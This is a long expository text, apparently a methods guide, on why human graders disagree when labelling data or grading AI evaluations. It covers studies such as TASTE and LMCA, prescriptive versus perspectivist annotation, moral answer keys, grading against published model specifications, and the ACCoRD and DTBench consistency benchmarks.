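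People can change their answers without being careless. Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact in each session. Some participants relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

### Collecting and sorting reasons

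*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked graders to explain their answers in natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Many graders chose different labels because they were judging different claims in the same text. The explanations also showed that in about 13% of the data, graders chose the same label but understood the text differently.

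*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted graders' explanations for their labels into categories and found that graders whose reasons fell into the same category usually chose the same label. This fits the idea that disagreement starts with how people reason about a text, but it would also happen if people picked a label first and then looked for a matching reason. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

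They propose inferring each grader's rule from the labels instead. Their method lists the concepts present in each text, such as a mention of a weapon, and fits a simple model of which concepts lead a given grader to answer "unsafe". They applied it to 350 conversations between users and a chatbot, each labelled by the same 123 people, and compared each person's rule with one inferred from safety experts' labels. Graders were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies, but some marked conversations unsafe because the user behaved badly, even when the chatbot responded well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user. The experts considered this safe, but the instructions were unclear on the point.

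This method needs many labels from each grader. A short LMCA critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 350 items at that pace would take each grader 29 to 88 hours. For slow conceptual items, it is usually more practical to ask graders for their reasons, or to record them discussing their disagreements, as Baig and colleagues did for TASTE. They sorted 129 disagreements about research proposals by main cause.

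| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different factual expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the prompt | 5% |
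| Other reasons | 19% |

Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, summarised the transcripts, derived the categories from those summaries and assigned each disagreement to one of them. Baig and colleagues say they reviewed all the AI-assisted work, but they do not report how often a person would have chosen the same category.

Assigning a disagreement a single main cause also hides any overlap between causes. In one published summary, two researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. One considered it a simple and necessary first step and said she hadn't seen any papers on it. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal, citing research that found jailbroken models sometimes lie. The two researchers weighted novelty differently and also knew different papers.

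The shares probably don't carry over to other tasks. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between graders, cites work on offensive language in which subjectivity was the dominant cause, ahead of carelessness, ambiguity and missing information. For choices between two AI replies, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists causes that hardly arise with research proposals, including differences over formatting, personal taste and whether the AI should have refused the request. The paper's categories came from 100 disagreements in each of two datasets, and three of its authors then independently sorted 50 new ones from each to see whether they agreed. Any builder who sorts reasons for disagreement should make a similar check, because graders can disagree about the causes too.

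### Comparing graders with each other

Some disagreement depends mainly on who the graders are. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) had people look for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of texts, even though the task and guidelines stayed the same. The researchers attribute most of this variation to who the graders were, because the batches with high and low agreement didn't differ in topic or round.

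Sometimes graders disagree only because one of them uses the scale differently. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new grader saw stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning graders saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. With rates that far apart, the new grader would have disagreed with each of the others on at least 36% of items even if all three had ranked them identically from least to most stigmatising. Comparing graders' average scores, and then their rankings of the items, helps distinguish a different threshold from a different view of the items.

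An "unsure" option can also make graders seem further apart than they are if "unsure" is counted the same as the opposite answer. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), most models disagreed with people on one set of questions mainly by answering "hard to say", not by choosing the opposite side.

Differences between social groups are harder to establish. Oesterling and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this reply unsafe, while older graders were more likely to accept it. The researchers don't claim that age caused the difference.

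With enough groups and items, some differences will appear by chance. A simple test is to shuffle the group labels among the graders many times and see how often a gap at least as large as the observed one appears. This test needs a fair number of graders in each group. LMCA had six graders and TASTE had ten, which is too few to tell a difference between groups from a difference between individuals.

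### Misreading, unclear texts and missing knowledge

Cooper and colleagues found that large disagreements about how much of a critique was correct often arose because graders had misjudged the proportion by eye. They could usually resolve these quickly. In their experience, differences of interpretation were perhaps the biggest source of hard-to-resolve disagreement, and different views on the underlying philosophical question mattered much less. They base this on impression rather than a count, and note that other graders might have had a different experience.

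Graders often had difficulty with vague critiques that hinted at a good objection. A grader who already knows the objection can easily fill in what's missing and give the critique credit for it. Critiques written by language models sometimes made a correct point and then explained it incorrectly, so graders had to decide how much credit the correct point deserved. Evaluation builders can detect this problem by asking graders to write down what they think a text claims before scoring it. If the graders' paraphrases differ, many of their scores will differ too.

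Model graders may also help to find such texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the study of 14 political-science concepts, compared language models with one of its three human graders at a time. Agreement fell sharply on the texts that divided the other two graders. On these texts, the models also disagreed more with one another, and most of them changed their answers more readily after small edits to the prompt. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts or codebooks. A text that divides several models is therefore worth a closer look, although their disagreement doesn't show whether the text's wording or its subject caused it.

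Disagreement is easy to fix when one grader hasn't read a relevant paper, but harder when graders must decide which knowledge to use. One LMCA position is that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, which hold roughly that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. The selected child would otherwise not have existed, so the choice does not make that child worse off. Many people find this compelling at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to person-affecting views. A grader who counts those objections will give the critique a lower score than one who judges only the written text.

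Graders also disagreed about whether a position had already taken a criticism into account. The critique of compulsory ethnic mixing in housing received overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. Anyone who proposes that the state should relocate households presumably knows that this limits people's choice of where to live. The critique could therefore be read as repeating a drawback that proponents already accept, or as identifying a serious one that the position never mentions. All four graders agreed that the critique attacked something central, and Cooper and colleagues trace the dispute to whether the position had already accounted for it. The scores alone can't rule out that the graders also valued personal choice differently.

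### Expectations, weights and intuitions

In the largest category in TASTE, graders differ in their factual expectations, not their values. For example, one researcher may expect a safety technique to work on future models while another doesn't. A fact would settle the matter, but nobody knows it yet. The two might agree completely about what makes research worthwhile.

Graders who share every expectation can still disagree because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose two graders both give proposal A a 5 for importance and a 2 for tractability (how feasible the work is), and give proposal B a 3 and a 4. If one grader weights importance at 0.7 and tractability at 0.3, and the other does the reverse, the first will rate A higher (4.1 to 3.3) and the second will rate B higher (3.7 to 2.9).

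| Weights (importance / tractability) | Proposal A | Proposal B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 | A |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Neither |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.7 | B |

The graders agree on every feature of both proposals but reach opposite conclusions. If the builder collects only overall scores, this disagreement looks the same as one caused by a misreading. Separate scores for each criterion would reveal the difference, because the graders would match on the criteria and differ on the total.

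When graders only choose between options, a builder can estimate their weights from the choices. Keswani and colleagues used this model for the kidney decisions:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

For each fact $F$, such as years on the waiting list, $A_F - B_F$ is the difference between the patients and $\beta_F$ is the weight the participant gives it. A sum near zero means the participant's weights make the patients almost equal. Participants changed their answers more often on comparisons like these. With the two proposals, a grader who weights importance at about 0.5 could likewise prefer A one day and B the next after a tiny shift in emphasis, so close calls cause inconsistency as well as disagreement.

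In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie offered an explanation of why value terms invite such splits. He called a concept essentially contested if people share it in the abstract but can't use it properly without endless disputes over how it applies. Art, democracy and social justice are standard examples. People use these terms to praise things that have several valued parts, and they can rank those parts differently without misusing the term. "Promising" works this way when applied to research, because importance, tractability and novelty all contribute to promise and the word's meaning doesn't determine which matters most. Gallie thought that both sides in such disputes could have respectable arguments, so the debate can be worthwhile even without a final answer.

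Freedom is another contested concept, and it caused one of the largest disagreements in LMCA. The position is that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only active interference by others can make someone unfree. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so it seems odd to say that only one of them is unfree to walk. Four graders gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They all gave it the maximum score for centrality, so they agreed about what it attacked, but they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, and discussion didn't settle it.

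By contrast, three graders gave the critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. That critique makes an identifiable mistake by looking for a hidden "ought" in the wrong premise, while the critique about freedom depends on an intuition that some people have more strongly than others. Both critiques are conceptual, so that property alone doesn't explain why only the one about freedom divided the graders.

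Cooper and colleagues found that graders sometimes could give no concrete reason for the difference when two strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 were less than 0.3 apart. Near the ends of the scale, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.10 usually had a concrete reason. A builder with limited time should therefore investigate large gaps, and small gaps near the ends, before small gaps in the middle.

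### Whether the same items always divide people

If contested concepts or unclear texts were the main cause of disagreement, the same items should divide graders however the builder asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 conversations, each with two AI replies. The graders were 33 people on a graduate computer science course, with two assigned to each conversation. In one task, they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other, the same two people saw both replies, chose the better one and said how much better it was.

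Overall agreement was similar in the two tasks, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for comparisons, but graders disagreed on different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its graders were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two tasks was only 0.25, where 1 means identical, and the correlation between the sizes of the disagreements was 0.2. Individuals were not very consistent either, since the preference implied by a person's separate scores matched the one they stated directly only 60% of the time. They conclude that very few items are universally ambiguous, and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

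The result is a good reason not to call an item ambiguous after two people have graded it once. It is weaker evidence that the format caused the change, because nobody repeated the task in the same format. Suppose 40% of items can divide graders, and each of these does so sharply one time in four. Each round of grading will then produce sharp disagreement on 10% of the items, and only a quarter of those will divide the graders again in the next round, giving an overlap of 0.25 even if the format made no difference. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so graders could easily have judged helpfulness in one round and harmlessness in the other.

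Other evidence suggests that format matters, but it has a similar weakness. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, every model agreed more with human graders when it assessed a court's opinion and the dissent together than when it assessed them separately. The human graders had read the two together, so the models may have agreed with them more simply because they saw the same material. To isolate the effect of format, a builder would need some graders to repeat the original format while others switch to the new one.

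### What a better procedure can remove

Better procedures, such as having graders check their work or discuss large differences in their scores, can remove most misreadings. Editing or dropping confusing texts also reduces disagreement, as does giving graders the relevant papers. In TASTE, misreading, confusing text, unfamiliar earlier work and uncertainty about the prompt together account for 37% of the disagreements. That figure is only a rough guide to how many would disappear if these problems were fixed, because two researchers who clear up a misreading may then discover that they also weight novelty differently.

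A builder can often remove differences in how graders use the scale, too. Examples of what each score means can bring graders' thresholds closer together, and a builder who only needs to order the items can compare rankings instead of raw scores. Graders may also differ on what the position's author already accepts and what background knowledge to assume, and a builder can partly remove these differences by stating both.

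Disagreements about factual expectations are harder to resolve. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow areas of expertise. This should help when one person knows more than another, but not when the evidence doesn't exist yet and two specialists make different forecasts.

A builder can make weights uniform by fixing them in the instructions. If every grader must give importance a weight of 0.7, then graders who agree on the criteria will all prefer proposal A. But this overrides the researcher who cares more about tractability without changing their mind. Intuitions are harder to standardize. The LMCA rubric tells graders to combine their own sense of what is intuitive with a guess at what the average person would find intuitive, and four graders who followed it still disagreed about the lost legs.

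## Deciding whether an item should have one right answer

Some disagreement remains after every improvement in procedure, as it did with the critique about freedom and the lost legs, so the builder has to decide what the grades should record. If an item should have one right answer, a grader who gives a different one has made an error, and the builder can retrain that grader, clarify the instructions or go with the majority. If the grades should record what different people think, those steps destroy data. The builder needs to decide before grading starts, because the decision affects what to ask graders, whom to recruit and how many.

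### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the two approaches their usual names. In prescriptive annotation, every grader applies the one belief that the builder wrote into the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, graders report their own beliefs. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general, but they object to datasets whose makers never chose between them, because the labels then reflect neither one consistent standard nor an interpretable range of views.

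To illustrate the difference, they randomly assigned 60 graders to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
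| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines produced the jump in kappa. The prevalence problem doesn't explain it, since the figures imply that the rarer answer made up 17% to 21% of the labels in every group. The control group disagreed about as much as the descriptive group, and on much the same posts, presumably because people who have only a short definition fill the gaps with their own views. An evaluation that asks whether a reply is "harmful" and adds a one-sentence definition is likely to have the same problem, even if its builder thinks the graders are applying a single standard.

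The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply detailed rules consistently, but not that the graders came to share the belief behind the rules or that the rules draw the line in the right place.

### The case for a single standard

The most practical argument for a single standard is that it makes scores comparable across labs. If one lab's graders count a blunt refusal as rude and another's don't, the first lab's model will get a lower politeness score even if the two models behave identically.

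A single standard also makes it easier to check the graders' work. When two graders differ, either one of them has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the builder can fix either problem. In descriptive annotation, a kappa of 0.20 could come from sincere disagreement or from people clicking at random, and the builder can't tell which from the coefficient alone.

Written guidelines also create accountability, because people can read and dispute them. A majority vote among anonymous graders gives critics no text to challenge. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) are sympathetic to keeping disagreement, but they point out that when a vote sets the boundary of hate speech, the boundary is hard to locate and therefore hard to contest, even if it is unfair.

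Finally, much disagreement has nothing to do with graders' outlooks. Some disagreements in TASTE were misreadings, and keeping every label in a dataset gives such mistakes the same status as considered opinions. Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, argues that defenders of disagreement confuse sincerity with truth. A sincere label is evidence about the grader's state of mind, which may include tiredness or hunger, but it is not necessarily a valid reading of the text. Valette adds that labelling is often tedious and badly paid, so some variation may come from working conditions.

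The main drawback of a single standard is that someone has to choose it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the choice can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it.

### The case for keeping the variation

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement often contains information about the item. They asked people which relation a sentence expresses between two medical terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. People were divided over a sentence that said that, when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer from the mention of a shortage that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't say so. The disagreement reflected a difference in clarity between the two sentences, which a majority label would have hidden.

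Aroyo and Welty also found that making guidelines more precise removed disagreement without improving quality. For example, guidelines from 2002 required graders to treat geographic relations as static. Under this rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the chaos of the nation's capital counts as locating her there. Graders who follow the rule will agree, but a natural reading is that she is somewhere else.

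In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different answers can't all be acceptable. For example, someone who is asked whether everything is OK replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." Graders can defend classifying this as either a yes or a no. Plank accepts a single gold label for questions on which people strongly agree, such as the capital of Italy, and distinguishes variation from errors such as lapses of attention.

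*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) develops these ideas into a programme called perspectivism. In its weak form, a builder collects many people's judgements but may still combine them into one label. In its strong form, the builder keeps all the labels when training or testing a model. One aim is to stop datasets from presenting the majority's opinion as objective fact.

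A majority vote can remove a minority's view from the labels. Suppose 30% of people find a certain kind of joke degrading. If a large, representative panel votes on 100 such jokes, the majority label will be "acceptable" for nearly all of them. A model can match the labels perfectly and still tell jokes that 30% of people find degrading.

The minority may also know more. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black graders were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If most graders don't know the dialect, someone who does will look like an outlier. Fleisig and colleagues point out that such a grader is biased in the statistical sense, being far from the average, but that the average itself may reflect prejudice. In a review of research on data labelling, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) call the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus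 trap". In evaluation, a combined label can also make it hard to distinguish a model's error from a disagreement between people, as *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes.

### Moral questions and answer keys

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues that, except in extreme cases, an answer key for tests of moral competence is unattainable and researchers should stop trying to build one. Snoswell and colleagues base this on reasonable pluralism, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions. They think this is true of most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Of the 69 papers they survey, 52 compared a language model's verdicts with reference answers, while only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

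Snoswell and colleagues object to using the majority's verdicts as the answer key. They argue that different ways of combining judgements give different results, with no way to choose among them, and that the combined judgements may contradict one another. For example, suppose three graders all accept that a reply is wrong if, and only if, it both misled and harmed the user.

| | Misled the user? | Harmed the user? | Wrong? |
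|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grader B | Yes | No | No |
| Grader C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each grader is consistent, but the majority's answers violate the rule that all three accept. A model that gave the majority's answers to the first two questions and then applied the rule correctly would be marked wrong on the third.

Snoswell and colleagues want models to reach verdicts within an acceptable range rather than match a key, and to give adequate reasons, treat morally similar cases consistently, and make only reasonable mistakes. Someone still has to decide which verdicts are unacceptable, and graders can disagree about that too. But a range is easier to defend than a single verdict. A builder can mark a recommendation of gratuitous cruelty as wrong without deciding how much a promise to a friend should count against a stranger's needs.

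### Removing noise while keeping dissent

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, take a middle view. They think answers to subjective questions can differ for good reasons but can also be careless or confused. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short tasks and pilot studies to reduce this noise, so that the remaining disagreement is more likely to be informative. How much disagreement a builder should keep depends on the task. Any disagreement about how often a name appears in a document is noise, but graders deciding whether a text is sexist have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so the builder should expect real differences.

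If a builder tries to reduce noise by dropping the graders who disagree most with the rest, people with unusual views will be among the first removed. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking whether graders agree with their own earlier answers, and describe using control items about which no reasonable person would disagree. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) instead examines the cues behind each label to estimate how much of the variation comes from errors and how much from different interpretations.

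These checks still require a decision about which answers are acceptable. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, a grader could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". It is harder to say whether someone who sees nothing hateful in a slur has an unusual view or is grading badly. Following the middle view therefore requires value judgements, but a builder can state them openly and limit them to the clearest cases.

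### What disagreement and agreement can prove

Disagreement does not prove that an item has no right answer. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 medical images. No expert agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time, and Cabitza and colleagues take this to show that the majority labels represented the experts poorly. But each patient either has the condition or doesn't, and the same pattern could appear if the majority were nearly always right. If 13 experts are each right 85% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time, while each expert will agree with it only about 85% of the time. Real experts share some training and so probably some errors, which would make the majority less accurate. Even so, their disagreement with the majority doesn't show that the majority label erased a valid perspective.

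The pluralism argument has a similar limit, because persistent disagreement doesn't settle whether a moral truth exists. Reasonable people disagree about free will, yet there may be a fact about it that nobody can demonstrate, and the same could be true of a moral question. Persistent disagreement is still good evidence that the builder has no answer key that everyone ought to accept, which is reason enough not to present a majority vote as one.

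Some answer keys are better than others even if, as Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position*, people always construct them. They describe a well-known dataset that divides mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its maker put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and users of the dataset can no longer tell which ones they were. The maker could have chosen different labels, but that wouldn't have changed which mushrooms poison the people who eat them. The example is a good reason to document how a key was made.

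Agreement among graders doesn't prove that an item has a right answer, or that they have found it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) note in *Discerning What Matters* that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Shared knowledge can also mislead graders. In Aroyo and Welty's research, medical experts said that a sentence about haemophilia and a related joint disease expressed a causal relation because they knew that one causes the other, although the sentence stated only that a physician had identified a relationship between them.

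Graders can also agree because a codebook forces them to. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence in which the researchers focused on high agreement. The researchers' scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. The labels were consistent, but few viewers would have thought they described how violent the programmes were.

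These examples count against the strongest claim in *Truth Is a Lie*, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and most closely related to agreement. If agreement determined truth, a minority could never be right against a settled majority, and we would lose one of the best reasons for preserving minority labels. The case for keeping variation is stronger without this theory, because it then requires only that some items allow several good answers and that the majority is sometimes wrong.

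### Measuring reasoning ability

The pattern of grades can't settle whether an item should have one right answer, so the builder has to consider what the evaluation is for. Purpose matters even when the labels are quite factual. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its makers merged the types into five, a newly trained model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on which distinctions the people choosing a landing site decide are important.

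If the purpose is to measure reasoning ability, the builder should require one answer wherever reasons can establish it, even if many people disagree. The critique that places Aunt Dahlia's hidden "ought" in the wrong premise deserves a low score even if most readers find it convincing, because a careful grader can point to the mistake. But a single score for the critique about freedom would be falsely precise, because graders who knew the subject still disagreed about it after discussion.

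The choice of graders matters as much as the choice of question. Kilov and colleagues tested five abilities: noticing morally relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching an overall judgement and recognising missing information. They did not score the moral verdicts themselves. In their first experiment, 590 members of the public compared responses by six language models and by people. On average, 72% of the graders chose the more popular response. With about 12 graders per comparison, coin tosses would have given a little over 60%, so agreement was better than chance but modest, even though the questions were narrower than a verdict. The method also lets a majority of non-experts decide who reasoned better, when a test of reasoning needs graders who can recognise a popular mistake. Kilov and colleagues raise the same objection about mathematics.

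### Representing a population's values

If the purpose is to find out what a population values, each grader's honest answer is part of the result. Röttger and colleagues cite research on harmful online content in eight countries. Views of sexually explicit language varied strongly between countries, while people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful. A single label for sexually explicit language would have hidden the differences between countries, which were the main finding. The evaluation should therefore report the distribution of answers, for example as soft labels.

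The builder has to say which population the graders represent. For a dataset on harassment of women journalists, researchers asked women journalists to do the grading. A sample of the general public would have answered a different question. Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum from expert-driven to democratic labelling, and count lived experience as a form of expertise. A majority vote is also a choice on this spectrum, because it gives everyone equal weight whether or not they know the subject or will suffer the consequences.

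Representing a population's views requires far more graders than most evaluations have. If 30% of a population holds a view, about 17% of random five-person panels will include nobody who holds it, and in about 16% most members will hold it. Even with 100 graders, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points. Röttger and colleagues mention a study of toxic language that used 641 graders but could cover only 15 texts. TASTE's four researchers per prompt are enough to show that researchers disagree, but not to estimate what share of the field prefers a given proposal.

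### Checking compliance with a published standard

A standard can leave much to the grader's judgement, as documents from two leading AI companies show. This can be true even of compliance checks, which seem well suited to prescriptive annotation because graders only have to apply an existing standard.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes it as an 84-page document written mainly for Claude itself. According to Azar (*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026), Anthropic uses it directly in training, including to rank responses, and it retains hard constraints such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. But *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It defines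 good values as genuine care together with the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than a fixed set of correct values.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. An earlier version, summarised in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, included default guidance on formatting and delivery, and explained how a model should balance a user's autonomy with precautions against harm. A grader can check formatting fairly easily, but to check that balance, they have to judge how serious the risk is and how far the choice belongs to the user.

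Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight, and the cheapest one leaves 35 minutes to change terminals. Under a strict rule to follow instructions, an assistant that books it has complied. Under a standard that calls for judgement, a grader must decide whether the user would accept a serious risk of missing the connection to save money. One grader may think the assistant should have booked the flight as instructed, while another may think it should have asked first, and both can support their answers from the text of the standard.

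Graders do two kinds of work with documents like these. For a hard constraint, they check whether the reply violated it, and disagreement usually means that someone made a mistake or that the wording is unclear. For everything else, they have to work out what the document's values imply in the particular case, even if they would have chosen different values. This requires knowing the whole document, including which considerations take priority. It also helps if graders name the value that decided the grade and can answer that the document doesn't settle the case, because the builder can then tell a misread reply from a gap in the standard.

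Builders who simplify the work by having graders tick off features of a reply and calculating compliance from the ticks can end up with more violations than people would find if they considered the rule itself. In an experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. The difference may be larger when the standard consists of values that graders have to balance.

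Reliance on judgement also weakens the accountability argument for a single standard. Anyone can read the constitution or the Model Spec, but the standard a reply has to meet depends partly on how graders interpret the text. Publishing their reasons in difficult cases would let others challenge those interpretations. Adding detailed rules until all graders agree would be riskier, because the evaluation could end up measuring compliance with the builder's rules instead of the company's document.

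## Narrowing the question and writing a codebook

Someone building an evaluation can sometimes avoid disagreement by asking graders a narrower question. Graders can assess a particular objection to utilitarianism, but nobody can mark "utilitarianism is the best moral theory" as right or wrong, even with a codebook of definitions, scales, examples and rules for answering. It therefore makes sense to narrow the question before writing the codebook.

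### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

LMCA is based on the idea that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues think this is especially true when graders see an argument next to the claims it responds to.

In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that the theory judges acts only by their consequences. He might cite the trolley problem, in which many people think it matters how someone causes a death, not only how many people die. Or he could object that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of well-being, since adding a happy person to an infinite total doesn't make it larger.

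Graders who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on a lot about Bob's two objections. Both are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. The objection about counterintuitive implications is more central to her view, but it always relies on intuition, so the objection about infinity is easier to make watertight. If Alice says she is defending utilitarianism only for finite cases, the objection about infinity becomes almost irrelevant. If she has already discussed the theory's counterintuitive implications, Bob adds little by merely pointing one out.

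Cooper and colleagues admit that the thesis is hard to justify theoretically. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet opponents often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is only indirect support, since people can agree that an argument is important but not on how strong it is. LMCA's own grades are better evidence. In one case, graders largely agreed on a critique's strength after discussion, even though they held opposite views on its conclusion.

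The approach fails when the argument is little more than the conclusion restated. If a position depends entirely on the existence of God and the critique denies that God exists, graders have to take a side to score it. Even when the approach works, it measures how well a model judges individual objections, not how well it weighs dozens of them to reach a sensible overall view. Cooper and colleagues assume that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions, which is plausible, but LMCA doesn't test it.

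### Consistency and derivable answers

The same team built two benchmarks that don't need graders' opinions on contested conclusions at all. The first, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), checks whether a model's answers contradict each other. For example, one instance of the model estimates the probability of a claim A, and another instance estimates the probability that A and B are both true. Since A is true whenever both are, the answers should satisfy

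$$P(A) \ge P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2 that some AI systems will be conscious by 2050, and 0.3 that some will be conscious and have legal rights by then. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and a builder can tell without having any view about consciousness.

Cooper and colleagues used 18 types of constraint on probabilities and preferences. Language models wrote close to 14,000 constraints, but only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved count towards a model's score in their combined index. Some human judgement is still necessary to confirm that the two questions in a constraint have the logical relationship it assumes.

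ACCoRD doesn't measure whether a model's views are true or even reasonable. A model will pass if it assigns high probability to an absurd claim and to everything that follows from it. A model that answers 0.5 to every question also satisfies the inequality above, although it would fail a test of whether the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" add up to the probability of A. Failing is more informative than passing, because if a model often contradicts itself on a set of questions, its users have good reason not to trust its reasoning about them.

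The second benchmark, DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), contains questions whose answers can be derived. The questions are about decisions by agents whose behaviour others can predict or copy. In the best-known example, Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or the closed box plus an open one containing $1,000. A predictor put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

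Philosophers disagree about what to do, but they can agree on what a given theory recommends. Evidential decision theory tells you to choose the act that has the highest expected value given that you choose it. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, taking one box is better when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p > 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above 0.5005. A grader can check this calculation regardless of which boxes they would take.

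According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 unscored questions about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. The score therefore measures whether a model can work out what a theory implies, but not whether it can judge which theory is better. It also leaves little room for improvement, since Anthropic's Fable 5 was answering 98% correctly by August 2026, compared with 40% for random guessing. The team's combined index gives ACCoRD and DTBench a weight of 20% each and LMCA 60%, so most of the index depends on human grades.

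### Defining the construct and its dimensions

A codebook should begin by defining the construct. In LMCA, this is roughly how far a critique would weaken a position for someone who found the position convincing and hadn't yet thought of any objections. Specifying that the person hasn't thought of any objections stops graders from marking down a good one because they have heard it many times.

The definition should also cover what doesn't count. Under the LMCA rubric, a critique of dualism that only points out that most philosophers reject it gets a strength of 0, because only arguments about the issue itself count. Some people would consider expert opinion evidence, so anyone using the scores should know about this choice. Graders are also supposed to read positions fairly literally. If the position is that one voting system is more resistant to tactical voting than another, the objection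 that the first elects more extreme candidates has a centrality of 0, because the position isn't that the first system is better overall.

The next step is to split the construct into dimensions. If graders can give only one score to a critique that makes nine bad arguments and one that refutes the position, one grader might reward the refutation and another punish the mistakes. LMCA lets graders record both. The critique gets as much credit for the refutation as if it had made only that argument, but a low score for correctness.

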